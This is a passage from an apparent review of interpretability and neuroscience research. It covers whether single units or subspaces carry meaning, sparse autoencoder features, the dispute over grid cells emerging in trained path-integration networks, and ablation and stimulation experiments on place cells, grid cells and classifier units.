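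A mathematical argument supports the same conclusion. Suppose that two units in one network receive inputs $p$ and $q$, and two units in another receive the rotated versions $(p+q)/\sqrt2$ and $(q-p)/\sqrt2$. A linear map converts either pair of inputs into the other. All four units then set negative values to zero. The first network's activations now bend where $p$ or $q$ crosses zero, and the second network's bend where $p+q$ or $q-p$ does. No linear map can move these bends, so the layers that follow no longer match.

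Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn this around. If two networks do match up to a linear map in two successive layers, then every unit in the earlier layer whose bend affects the task must have a counterpart in the other network, apart from a change of scale. They prove that the share of matched units is at least

$$\frac{m}{d}$$

where $d$ is the number of units in the layer and $m$ is the smallest number that the task requires. If a layer has 100 units and the task needs at least 80, then at least 80% must match.

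The guarantee weakens quickly as a network gains excess capacity. With 10,000 units and the same task, it covers only 0.8% of them. Yamins and Nayebi's theorems are about networks with little excess capacity that solve hard tasks, and it is unclear how closely a large trained model fits that description. The theorems do show why rotation matters once each unit applies its own nonlinearity. A transformer's residual stream doesn't apply a nonlinearity to each coordinate, so this argument gives less reason to expect meaningful axes there than in the units of a feed-forward layer.

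### Modules that no single unit reveals

Even where axes matter, a network can be organised in ways that its individual units do not show. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for double dissociations, in which damage to one part of a network impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second part does the reverse. They trained recurrent networks on 11 tasks borrowed from cognitive experiments and focused on two that share no computation. One task was to respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and the other was to report which of two stimuli was stronger.

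In networks whose activations are always positive (they used a function called softplus), 74% of the units specialised in one of the two tasks. In networks whose activations range from −1 to 1 (tanh), only 30% did. For each kind of network, they searched for two groups of units, one for each task. They also searched for a rotation, or a more general linear transformation, that would put the two tasks into separate subspaces. They then set each group or subspace to zero while the network performed the tasks, and scored how selective the damage was:

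| What they removed | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by any invertible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, removing groups of units did so much unintended damage that it cancelled out any selective effect, and a more thorough search for better groups raised the score only to 0.08. After a rotation, the two tasks could be separated. A researcher who looked only at units would have concluded that the network used the same mechanism for both.

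A flexible search is more likely to find some separation, but Saha and colleagues scored the results on data they had not used in the search. The best score for tanh networks is still lower than the score softplus networks reach with plain groups of units. The choice of activation function seems to affect both how separate the tasks are and whether the separation lines up with the units.

Saha and colleagues make a similar claim about content and style in image models, and about grammar and meaning in language models. For these models, they checked whether an input's nearest neighbours in one subspace shared, for example, its content but not its style. This shows that a model's activations can be divided neatly into subspaces, but it is weaker evidence about how the model uses them than removing a subspace and finding that the model fails at a task.

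### Sparse autoencoders and the search for basic parts

If single units are not the right parts, a sparse autoencoder might find the ones that are. Some researchers have hoped that sparse autoencoders would produce a complete and unique list of a network's basic features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested two parts of this hope in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

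"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" shows that the autoencoders' dictionaries are incomplete by combining features from autoencoders of different sizes, a method it calls stitching. It also trains a second autoencoder on the first one's dictionary to rewrite feature directions as combinations of simpler ones. Many features from a large autoencoder turned out to be combinations of features from a smaller one, so they were not basic.

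The sparseness penalty can produce such compounds on its own. Imagine a network that stores "red" and "square" as two perpendicular directions. A dictionary with those two entries describes a red square by using each at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2. A larger dictionary can include a third entry of the same length, pointing halfway between them. That entry alone can describe a red square, at a strength of $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of about 1.41. If red squares are common, training will favour a "red square" feature, although the network stores colour and shape separately.

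Leask and colleagues suggest choosing an autoencoder size to suit the task, unless someone finds a better way to identify basic parts. Individual features can differ between separately trained autoencoders, but Hu and colleagues cite work in which the features occupied much the same subspaces. The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku illustrates a possible reason, because one could divide the same curve among ten features or twenty. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of what to examine, whether a unit, a feature or a subspace, as a hypothesis and testing it against the alternatives.

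### A defence of the single neuron

Whittington and Dorrell accept much of the case for studying populations but warn that looking only at populations can also mislead. Their main example is place cells and grid cells. If researchers record each type while a rodent explores a room and use PCA to reduce the activity to a few dimensions, the two plots look very similar, even though the rate maps of single place cells look nothing like those of single grid cells. The difference in rate maps led theorists to propose separate attractor models for the two types and separate purposes: memory for place cells, and a reusable description of space for grid cells.

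They concede that this is "slightly a straw man", because other population analyses would tell the two types apart. For example, if the animal changed rooms, remapping would make the PCA plots differ. They claim only that single neurons usefully constrain theories about the brain's algorithm, not that studying them is the only way to succeed.

Gardner and colleagues' method should distinguish place cells from grid cells within one room, at least if researchers analyse one grid module at a time. The activity of place cells that cover an open floor should form a sheet with no holes, rather than the torus formed by a grid module. But researchers would first have to sort the grid cells into modules, which Gardner and colleagues did by looking at single neurons.

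Whittington and Dorrell also describe a small artificial network that learns a puzzle like the one in the table of objects and tests. Each input has an extra coordinate that separates the two answers. When the separation is large, the network relies on it and represents the four inputs with two units. When it is small, the network solves the puzzle without this shortcut, using a separate unit for each input. Looking at the units makes it obvious which algorithm the network learned. Counting the dimensions of the activity would probably also distinguish the two solutions, but it would be harder to tell from the count that each unit in the second solution represents one input.

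## Networks trained to navigate and the dispute over grid cells

The torus describes how the grid cells in a module relate to one another, but not why brains represent location this way. To study why, researchers train a recurrent network on path integration and then look for grid units. If grid units appear without anyone designing them, they may be a natural solution to tracking one's own movement. From 2018 onwards, several groups reported that grid units did appear. Critics then trained thousands of similar networks and found that nearly all learned path integration but very few developed grid units.

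### The experiment

A simulated rat wanders around a square box, often 2.2 m wide. The network receives the rat's starting position and then its velocity at each time step, and has to output the rat's current position. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of leaky dynamics on predictive path integration accuracy*, use the update rule

$$\mathbf r_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf r_t+\alpha\,f\big(W_{\text{rec}}\,\mathbf r_t+W_{\text{in}}\,\mathbf v_t\big)$$

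Here $\mathbf r_t$ is the list of activations at time $t$, $\mathbf v_t$ is the velocity, $W_{\text{rec}}$ and $W_{\text{in}}$ are the recurrent and input weights, and $f$ is the nonlinearity. The number $\alpha$ sets how quickly old activations fade, and setting it to 1 gives a plain recurrent network. Output weights turn the activations into a prediction of position, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The researchers then run the network along many paths, draw a rate map for each unit and compute its grid score.

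The task doesn't require grid units. A network that has to output the coordinates $x$ and $y$ needs only two units. One holds the rat's distance from the west wall, the other its distance from the south wall, and each adds the latest movement to its total. Their rate maps are smooth ramps. Noise would make the totals drift, and training might not find this solution, but because it exists, the task alone can't explain a lattice.

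The researcher makes several choices that could matter:

| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Target for the output | Coordinates, or the activations of a set of simulated place cells |
| Shape of the simulated place fields | A Gaussian bump, or a bump with an inhibitory surround |
| Nonlinearity | Tanh, which allows negative activations, or ReLU, which turns them into zero |
| Regularisation | Penalties on large weights or activations, or dropout, which switches off random units during training |

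### Early reports of grid units

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of Grid-Like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks of 100 tanh units to output coordinates. They added noise to every unit and penalised large activations and large input and output weights. After training, they sorted the units into types by inspecting their rate maps. Some had several fields on a regular lattice. Others responded along a wall or in parallel bands, and most of the rest had stable but irregular fields.

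The networks' lattices followed the shape of the arena, rectangular in a square arena and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal ones, whereas real grid cells form hexagonal lattices even in square boxes. Cueva and Wei pointed out that laboratory rats have usually lived in spaces of various shapes, and suggested testing rats raised in a single square environment. They also found that border units appeared early in training and grid-like units later, which roughly matches the order in young rats. That could simply be because coarse responses are easier to learn than fine ones.

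In the same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues published a larger model in *Nature*. Its recurrent part was an LSTM, a network with gates that control what it remembers, and its training targets included simulated place cells with Gaussian fields. The grid-like units appeared in an ordinary layer after the recurrent part, where dropout switched off half the units at each training step. Kwon reported in *Artificial Intelligence Mimics Navigation Cells in the Brain* that Edvard Moser, who co-discovered grid cells, found it striking that such a different approach had produced the biological pattern.

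Ben Sorscher and colleagues argued in 2019 that the hexagonal patterns in Banino's network were indistinguishable from low-pass filtered noise, which is made by blurring a map of random numbers. Such noise serves as a baseline for grid-like units, as smooth random maps do for place-like units. A few of the blurred maps will have six blobs around a seventh by chance, so a few high grid scores in a network with hundreds of units are weak evidence of grid cells.

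Sorscher and colleagues trained plain recurrent networks with ReLU units and gave the simulated place cells an inhibitory surround. These networks produced much more convincing hexagonal lattices. In the highlights of their 2023 paper in *Neuron*, they write that "RNNs trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells", but do not mention the surround.

### Why the target matters

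Any rate map is a sum of waves of activity that cross the floor in different directions. Long waves produce broad hills, while a lattice requires waves of a single length, short enough to repeat within the box. The output layer can only take weighted sums of the units, so a network with limited resources does best if its units vary at the wavelengths that are strongest in the target.

The target in Sorscher's networks was a difference of softmaxes. For a simulated place cell with its centre at $\mathbf c_k$ and a rat at $\mathbf x$, the formula is

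$$P_k(\mathbf x)=\frac{e^{-\|\mathbf x-\mathbf c_k\|^2/2\sigma_E^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|\mathbf x-\mathbf c_j\|^2/2\sigma_E^2}}-\frac{e^{-\|\mathbf x-\mathbf c_k\|^2/2\sigma_I^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|\mathbf x-\mathbf c_j\|^2/2\sigma_I^2}}$$

The first term is a narrow bump of width $\sigma_E$, and the second is a wider bump of width $\sigma_I$. Each term sums to 1 across all the place cells, so their difference sums to 0. If the centres cover the floor evenly, each place cell's field is a narrow peak minus a wide, shallow peak of the same volume.

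Suppose that $\sigma_E$ is 12 cm and $\sigma_I$ is 24 cm. On a large floor, the strength of each wavelength in three possible targets is roughly as follows (only the size matters, not the sign):

| Wavelength | Gaussian | Difference of softmaxes | Difference of two Gaussians of equal height |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wave (uniform activity) | 1.00 | 0.00 | −3.00 |
| 151 cm | 0.88 | 0.28 | −1.54 |
| 75 cm | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
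| 50 cm | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 38 cm | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The Gaussian target's spatial frequency spectrum peaks at zero, so training on it does not favour a repeating pattern. The difference of softmaxes has no uniform component, and its spectrum peaks at a wavelength of about 78 cm, which fits nearly three times across a 2.2 m box. This target therefore itself favours a pattern that repeats at that scale.

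This still doesn't determine whether the pattern is stripes, squares or hexagons, because waves of the right length can run in any direction. The ban on negative activations may decide between them. To keep a wave pattern above zero, the network has to add a constant level of activity. For patterns with a standard deviation of 1, that constant is 2 for a square lattice, 1.41 for stripes and 1.22 for a hexagonal lattice, which is made of three waves with directions 60° apart. A hexagonal pattern therefore needs the least added activity. Dorrell and Whittington mention this kind of efficiency as one of two explanations for the hexagons in such models.

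The argument does not involve movement. Sorscher and colleagues had shown that simple autoencoders, which receive no velocity input and perform no integration, can develop grid units when trained on these targets.

### No Free Lunch

For *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration to test how often grid units emerge. They varied the architecture, nonlinearity, training algorithm, target and regularisation. Most networks learned the task, defined as reaching an average position error below 10 cm. Few developed grid units, even though a network needed only one unit scoring above a threshold to pass.

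The share of networks that passed depends on which settings the researchers tried, so it isn't the probability that path integration leads to grid cells. But they concentrated on settings close to those that had already produced grid units in published work, which should have raised the share.

The training target made the biggest difference. Networks trained to output coordinates or Gaussian place fields did not develop grid units. Lattices appeared only with the difference of softmaxes and a small set of similar targets. Sorscher's papers described the target as a difference of two Gaussians of equal height, but Schaeffer and colleagues found the difference of softmaxes in the code. The last column of the table shows why this distinction matters. With equal heights, the wider Gaussian has four times the volume, and the uniform component dominates. Such a field is also zero at its own centre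 and negative everywhere around it, so it doesn't resemble a place field. Networks trained on it produced no grids.

Schaeffer and colleagues then varied the heights of the two Gaussians within the range where Sorscher's theory predicts a lattice. One of the 1,086 runs did better than the difference of softmaxes, but two others with the same settings and different random seeds did badly. In the successful run, the narrow Gaussian was 3.57 times as tall as the wide one, close to the ratio of 4 at which the two volumes cancel if one Gaussian is twice as wide as the other. A target with the right frequencies seems to be necessary but not sufficient for a lattice in these networks.

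Even the successful networks lacked some properties of real grid cells. Almost all of them had only one module, whereas a rat has several. The lattice spacing grew with $\sigma_E$, which the researchers had chosen, so the networks could not predict the spacing in an animal. Real place cells have fields of different sizes, and a single cell often has more than one field. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated place cells this variety, the networks tracked position just as well but no longer developed grid units.

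In the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), Ila Fiete, one of the three researchers, said that relaxing any of the requirements on the output greatly reduced a network's ability to produce grid cells. The team concluded that such networks would have been very unlikely to predict grid cells if researchers hadn't already known about them. This is a fair test of a model meant to explain why grid cells exist, and the trained networks do badly on it.

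### The reply and the second rebuttal

Sorscher and colleagues responded in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. They took the criticism to be that they had tuned their networks without saying so and argued that their theory already explained which networks would fail. They also released code in which Gaussian targets produced lattices and reported that the difference of softmaxes worked over a range of widths.

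In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered that earlier papers had chosen a target that favours a lattice and then presented the lattice as a result of path integration. They objected to this, not to tuning. The reply they were answering supports them on this point, because if a theory about the frequencies in the target explains when grid units appear, path integration alone does not explain it.

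They also examined the new code, which used an LSTM followed by a separate layer with 50% dropout, as in Banino's model, and produced square lattices. The lattices disappeared when they reduced or removed the dropout, or changed the learning rate or the training algorithm, but path integration remained accurate in each case. In plain recurrent networks, they tried Gaussian fields with widths from 5 to 50 cm, and the units generally scored worse than filtered noise. Sorscher's objection to Banino's network therefore also applied to Gaussian targets in Sorscher's own kind of network.

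The two sides disagreed about widths partly because they tested different ranges. The reply showed results from 11 to 13 cm, while Schaeffer and colleagues had tried 8 to 20 cm and seen grid units disappear after small changes in width. Their original test used 1,024 units and the reply used 4,096, so they repeated the test with 4,096 and again found that the lattices depended heavily on the width.

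They also tested the claim that non-negative activations favour hexagons. Replacing tanh with ReLU raised the hexagonal grid scores, but it raised the scores for square lattices even more, and both patterns appeared in the same networks. The calculation about wasted activity holds for an ideal pattern, but evidently doesn't determine what a trained network learns.

More recent networks are often still trained on the disputed target. Zhang and colleagues used a difference of softmaxes with widths of 20 and 40 cm, and compared plain networks with ones in which old activations fade gradually ($\alpha$ below 1). The networks with gradual fading tracked position more accurately and had more regular hexagonal maps. This result could help engineers choose a network, but it doesn't show that path integration creates lattices, because both kinds of network learned from a target that favours them.

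There is at least one other way to get hexagons. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization*, used ordinary Gaussian place fields but rescaled the velocity input so that

$$\|\mathbf r(\mathbf x+\Delta\mathbf x)-\mathbf r(\mathbf x)\|\approx s\,\|\Delta\mathbf x\|$$

for small movements $\Delta\mathbf x$. A step of 1 cm then changes the activations by the same amount in every direction. With this rule, several kinds of recurrent network developed hexagonal lattices. An inhibitory surround is therefore not essential, but these networks still needed a condition beyond accurate path integration. They also had separate modules only because the researchers had built them in.

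### The continuous attractor model

Theorists had a detailed account of how grid cells might perform path integration long before these training experiments. In a continuous attractor network, each neuron excites its close neighbours and inhibits neurons slightly further away. (Neighbours here are neurons with similar firing fields, which need not be next to each other in the brain.) The activity $r$ changes according to

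$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-r+g(W\star r)$$

where $W\star r$ is the total input that each neuron receives from the others and $g$ is a nonlinearity. Left alone, activity fades because of the $-r$ term. A wave of activity grows if the connections amplify it faster than it fades. If $W$ is a suitable narrow Gaussian minus a wider one, this happens for waves of intermediate length, and the activity settles into evenly spaced bumps.

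The mathematics of the attractor model closely resembles the frequency argument about training targets. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that, in Sorscher's theory, training on a target changes a network's activations roughly as the attractor model's equation does, with the correlations between targets in place of the connections. The difference of Gaussians is in the connections of the attractor model and in the training target of Sorscher's networks.

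The bumps have to move with the animal to track its movement. Conjunctive cells produce this shift. They receive input from grid cells with the same lattice and excite grid cells with slightly shifted lattices. When the rat heads east, the conjunctive cells tuned to east become the most active, so all the bumps move east together. When the rat stands still, the effects of cells tuned to opposite directions cancel, and the pattern stays where it is.

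Experimenters have confirmed a one-dimensional version of this circuit in fruit flies, which use it to track their heading. For mammals, Dorrell and Whittington rely most on the match between this circuit and the connections between layers II and III of the entorhinal cortex. Those connections were inferred from spike timing, and two neurons can fire in close succession because they share an input, even if neither connects to the other. It would be a surprising coincidence, though, if shared inputs also produced a shift along each conjunctive cell's preferred direction.

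The attractor model also has built-in assumptions, because its designers chose connections that produce a lattice. Cueva and Wei saw this fine-tuning as a reason to train networks instead. But the model predicted that grid cells would keep their relationships to one another in new environments and during sleep, and recordings later confirmed this. Few of the trained networks have led to a comparable prediction.

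### Band-like units that do the work

Dorrell and Whittington describe studies by Schøyen, Pettersen and their colleagues in which plain recurrent networks learned both grid units and a population of band-like units, which respond in parallel stripes across the floor. The band-like units seemed to do the path integration, and the networks could still track position without their grid units. A trained network with hexagonal rate maps therefore may not work like an attractor network, even though one might expect it to.

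Chu and colleagues explain this as a division of the problem into two one-dimensional ones. One group of units could track movement along one direction, and a second group along a direction 60° away. Each group needs only a ring of units that become active in turn as the rat advances and start again after, say, 70 cm. On a rate map, each unit in these rings has parallel bands. Another unit could become active only where a band from one group crosses a band from the other. Because the crossings form a hexagonal lattice, this unit would look like a perfect grid unit, but removing it would leave both rings working normally.

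According to this account, the networks build grid units from the bands because the training target rewards a lattice. In the attractor model, the grid cells are part of the circuit that updates the animal's estimate of its position, and the animal could not track its movement without them. Two systems with nearly identical rate maps can therefore use very different mechanisms.

Researchers also cannot tell from rate maps which of the two mechanisms a brain uses. Neurons with band-like firing patterns have been reported in the entorhinal cortex, although Cueva and Wei noted that these bands were less clear than those in trained networks. The measured connections are better evidence, and they favour the attractor model.

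### What path integration contributes

Dorrell and Whittington take a position between the two sides. They don't think the theory is refuted because grid units need particular settings, since the brain could use those settings. They are more concerned that the theory depends on an inhibitory surround, because a plain Gaussian fits real place cells better.

The dispute often conflated two properties: the hexagonal maps of individual units and the orientation those maps share within a real module. A target with the right frequencies can produce hexagonal maps without path integration, but they don't share an orientation. When researchers train a network on the same kind of target and also require path integration, the lattices line up. So the critics were right that the target produces the hexagons, but path integration helps explain their alignment. A grid score cannot detect this alignment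 because it measures each unit separately.

A more direct derivation comes from Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*. They did not train a network on simulated place cells. Instead, they searched for the best set of rate maps $\mathbf g(\mathbf x)$ that satisfies

$$\mathbf g(\mathbf x+\Delta\mathbf x)=T(\Delta\mathbf x)\,\mathbf g(\mathbf x)$$

where the matrix $T$ depends on the movement but not on the starting point. "One step north" then has the same effect on the code everywhere. This condition forces every map to be a sum of waves from a limited set. Activations must also be non-negative and bounded, and different locations must have clearly different codes.

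These requirements lead to grid modules in stages. Keeping a map above zero takes a family of related waves, which produces a lattice. Because the units share a limited set of waves, they work best as shifted copies of one another, as in a real module. The need to separate distant locations favours long waves, while the limited area the animal visits favours short ones. Hexagonal lattices make the best use of the range in between. This second preference for intermediate wavelengths comes from the size of the animal's territory and the precision it needs, not from the shape of a place field.

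Several modules appear only if the objective stops rewarding the network for pushing apart locations whose codes are already easy to tell apart. A track with 12 positions shows why. Three cells that repeat every three steps and four cells that repeat every four steps give each position its own pair of active cells, so seven cells distinguish all 12 positions. With periods of two and four steps, six cells distinguish only four positions, so the periods should not be simple multiples of each other. But a weighted sum is not enough to read such a code. Adding up the two cells that are active at one position gives 2 there and 1 at five other positions, so the decoder also needs a threshold to pick out the right one.

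Dorrell and Whittington compared the best codes under different requirements, always with non-negative activations and fewer neurons than positions:

| How the objective measures separation | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Place cells with several irregular fields | Several modules of grid cells |

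Ordinary place cells are best in all four cases if there are enough neurons to give every position its own cell. Grid cells are thus the most efficient code for location when an animal has a limited number of neurons, needs to distinguish many places and has to update its position as it moves, but not in general. Dorrell and Whittington describe grid cells as a biologically plausible, precise and nonlinearly decodable code for position that supports path integration.

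This is a better explanation than "path integration produces grid cells" because it predicts what should change when an ingredient is missing, but it rests on less independent evidence than it may seem to. The reviewers know of only two models in which several aligned modules emerge without being built in. One is their own, and the other, by Schaeffer and colleagues, uses the same nonlinear objective. Still, it is encouraging that the strongest critics of the earlier networks went on to obtain grid modules from path integration plus a set of explicit constraints.

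No model of this kind yet accounts for hexagonal maps, shared lattices, multiple modules and conjunctive cells together. Models with a separate matrix for each movement produce several modules but leave out the neurons that carry the velocity signal, so they cannot explain conjunctive cells. Plain recurrent networks receive velocity as an input, but they tend to use band-like units and produce one module. It is also unclear which constraints a plain network needs to develop grid cells. The theory fits less well outside flat, regular boxes. Grid cells recorded in three dimensions have scattered fields, whereas most theories predict a densely packed lattice. In a trapezoidal room, the lattice bends near the walls.

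### Inferring a function from a resemblance

The original argument for trained networks was that a network that develops the same units as a brain is probably solving the same problem. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this inference can fail because different objectives can produce the same units, as when an autoencoder that never moves develops grids. Networks trained on the same objective can also develop different units, as most of their 11,000 networks did. They expect training to be a more reliable guide to the variables a population has to represent than to the tuning of its individual units. The torus result from Xu and colleagues is consistent with this, since path integration determined the shape of the population's activity but not the hexagonal firing patterns.

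Comparing a network with many neurons at once does not necessarily solve the problem. In 2021, Nayebi and colleagues used weighted sums of the rate maps in trained networks to predict the rate maps of neurons in the mouse entorhinal cortex. Their best networks predicted these maps almost as well as recordings from other mice did. But those networks relied on the difference of softmaxes, and similar networks develop few grid units and only one module.

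Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the networks scored well because they offered a great variety of maps to combine. They measured this variety with the participation ratio,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where each $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one principal direction. If the variance is equal in ten directions and zero elsewhere, the ratio is 10, and if one direction contains almost all of it, the ratio is close to 1. Across five architectures, networks with higher ratios had also predicted the mouse neurons better. The researchers called this preliminary evidence, but two other groups found a similar relationship in studies of macaque vision and human hearing. A high score may therefore reflect how many different patterns a network contains, whether or not it tracks position the way a mouse does.

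## Does switching a selective unit off change behaviour?

Some of the networks in the grid-cell dispute could still track their position without their grid units, and the units' rate maps would not have shown this. To find out whether an animal relies on its grid cells or place cells, experimenters likewise have to change the cells' activity and see whether the animal behaves differently.

### Disrupting grid cells

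Grid cells are hard to remove on their own because they are mixed in with border cells, head-direction cells and many neurons with irregular firing fields. Gil and colleagues (2018) tried to affect them selectively by deleting NMDA receptors from the medial entorhinal cortex and nearby areas of young mice. Neurons use these receptors to receive signals and adjust their connections. According to *Task-anchored grid cell firing is selectively associated with successful path integration-dependent behaviour* (Clark and Nolan, 2024), the mice had fewer detectable grid cells, while other spatial cells changed less. The mice were worse at path integration but not at other spatial tasks.

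A mouse with poor eyesight or a poor memory should do worse on most spatial tasks, so a deficit in path integration alone suggests a more specific cause. But *Spatial memory deficits in Alzheimer's disease and their connection to cognitive maps' formation by place cells and grid cells* reports that the deletion also made the region's main excitatory cells less selective for location, so its effects were not limited to grid cells. Clark and Nolan add that other changes in the circuit could have caused the deficit, and that other circuits may have compensated on the tasks that seemed unaffected.

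*Impaired Path Integration and Grid Cell Spatial Periodicity in Mice Lacking GluA1-Containing AMPA Receptors* (Allen, Gil and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier, even less selective experiment on mice that lack part of a different receptor. These mice had less regular grids and were worse at carrying food home when they had to navigate by tracking their own movements. Previous work had found that their place cells were also less selective, so the irregular grids may not explain the worse performance.

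*Disruption of the grid cell network in a mouse model of early Alzheimer's disease* gives some idea of how large such deficits can be. Mice left a refuge in complete darkness, found a food pellet and tried to return. Healthy adults reached the refuge on their first contact with the wall 57% of the time, compared with 29% for diseased adults. Among young mice, the figures were 58% and 38%. The diseased mice had abnormal grid cells, but they also do badly in mazes, and the researchers tested path integration and recorded neurons in separate groups of mice.

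Clark and Nolan avoided these side effects by using natural variation instead of damage. They recorded 103 grid cells in nine healthy mice that had learned to stop for a reward at one place on a 2 m virtual track. On some trials a visual cue marked the place, and on others the mice had to remember how far to run. Over a whole session, 68 of the grid cells fired mainly at fixed positions on the track. Another 32 fired at regular intervals of distance run, but not at the same positions on each trial. Many cells switched between these two modes during a session, and cells recorded together tended to switch together.

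When the cue was visible, the mice did equally well whether or not their grid cells were anchored to the track. Without the cue, they did better when the cells were anchored. This fits a specific role for grid cells in path integration, and the mice had no missing receptors to complicate the comparison. But the result is a correlation, and inattention might make a mouse lose its place and its grid cells lose their anchoring at the same time, without either causing the other.

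### Activating place cells

In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) switched on chosen individual neurons. Mice with their heads held still moved along a 2 m virtual track. To earn sugar water, a mouse had to wait three seconds in the reward zone and lick at least three times. It failed the trial if it licked more than ten times elsewhere or ran into the wall at the end.

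The mice's hippocampal neurons contained one protein that glows when a neuron is active and another that makes it fire under laser light. In each session, the researchers first imaged about 600 neurons during 15 minutes of ordinary trials and found about 140 with place fields. They then chose a group of neurons with fields in the reward zone, with fields near the start, or with no place fields. Each time the mouse crossed the middle of the track, the laser stimulated the chosen group over one second. In sessions that targeted place cells, about 14 of those cells responded reliably.

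Activating reward-zone cells made the mice lick more in the middle of the track, where there was no reward. Licking tended to increase more when more of the targeted cells responded, but the number of responding cells accounted for only about a third of the variation across 12 sessions (R² = 0.34). Activating neurons without place fields did not increase licking, even though more neurons responded in those sessions, so general excitation of the hippocampus can't explain the effect.

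These reward-zone cells might signal an expected reward instead of a location, which could also cause licking. The start-zone cells help distinguish these explanations, because they are normally active when the mouse is running fast and hardly licking. When the laser activated them in the middle of the track, the mice spent more time beyond the reward zone, as expected if the mice behaved as though they were closer to the start.

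The laser probably also activated some neurons above or below the layer the researchers imaged. Activating the reward-zone cells also reduced licking in the real reward zone. But each cell was usually less active during stimulation than when the mouse crossed the cell's place field, so the effect did not require abnormally strong firing. The experiment is good evidence that a small number of place cells can influence where a mouse expects its reward. It does not show that the mouse needs those particular cells, because the researchers did not silence any.

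### Removing units from image classifiers

In an artificial network, researchers can set one unit to zero, leave everything else unchanged and test the network on thousands of images. Ari Morcos and colleagues did this in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018) to find out whether selective units matter more than others. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

$$\text{SI}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

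where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 for beagles and 2 for everything else scores 0.5. They then ablated units and measured how much the network's overall accuracy fell. A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much damage its removal caused.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, a follow-up by Bolei Zhou and colleagues from the same year, also found that a unit's selectivity does not predict how much removing it affects overall accuracy. But removing a single unit could greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes, and selectivity predicted that loss well. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, attribute the contrast to the different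 measures of importance.

Some made-up numbers show how both findings can be true. Suppose that a network sorts images into 1,000 equally common classes. One unit responds only to beagles, and another responds a little to everything:

| Unit removed | Loss of accuracy on beagles | Loss on each other class | Loss overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle unit | 50 points | 0 | 0.05 points |
| Unselective unit | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

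Removing the unselective unit lowers overall accuracy ten times as much as removing the beagle unit, although removing the beagle unit severely reduces accuracy on beagles. Someone shrinking the network would therefore keep the unselective unit, but the beagle unit is the better one to study to learn how the network recognises beagles.

Neither experiment shows whether a network has to learn selective units, because both teams started with networks that already had them. Matthew Leavitt and Morcos tested this in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (2020) by changing the training objective to

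$$L=L_{\text{class}}-\alpha\,\overline{\text{SI}}$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss and $\overline{\text{SI}}$ is the average class selectivity of the network's units. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity, and a positive one rewards it.

In a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, cutting selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not affect accuracy. Reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by only about 2%. In a larger network with 200 classes, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network and dataset tested.

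This is consistent with the damage to individual classes that Zhou and colleagues found. An ordinary network can depend on its beagle unit even if different training would have given it another way to recognise beagles. Units with almost no class preference individually can also identify a class together, as in a population code. The penalty therefore shows that selectivity in single units is largely optional for this task, but networks that have selective units may still use them.

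Bau and colleagues combined ablation with labels in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020). They studied a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene and found the 20 units in one layer whose removal most reduced its accuracy on ski resorts. Several of the most important units responded to things such as snow and mountain tops. Removing all 20 lowered accuracy on ski resorts from about 81% to 54% in a test where guessing scores 50%. Accuracy across all 365 scenes fell by less than one percentage point.

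They also examined a network that generates pictures. Switching off units that matched trees tended to remove trees from the pictures. Activating units that matched doors added doors to buildings but usually not to the sky. Because the effect of the door units depends on the rest of the scene, calling them "units that draw doors" would leave out part of the mechanism.

### Face-selective units

Faces are a useful test because the human brain has regions that respond more to faces than to anything else, and electrically stimulating these regions can distort how people see faces. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, looked for similar units in 35 trained networks, using the same images that neuroscientists use to locate face regions in people. They counted a unit as face-selective only if it responded significantly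 more to faces than to each of the other categories, such as bodies, scenes and objects. They found face-selective units in the trained networks, but none of 20 untrained networks passed the same test for faces, bodies and scenes. Place-like units, by contrast, also occur in networks with random weights.

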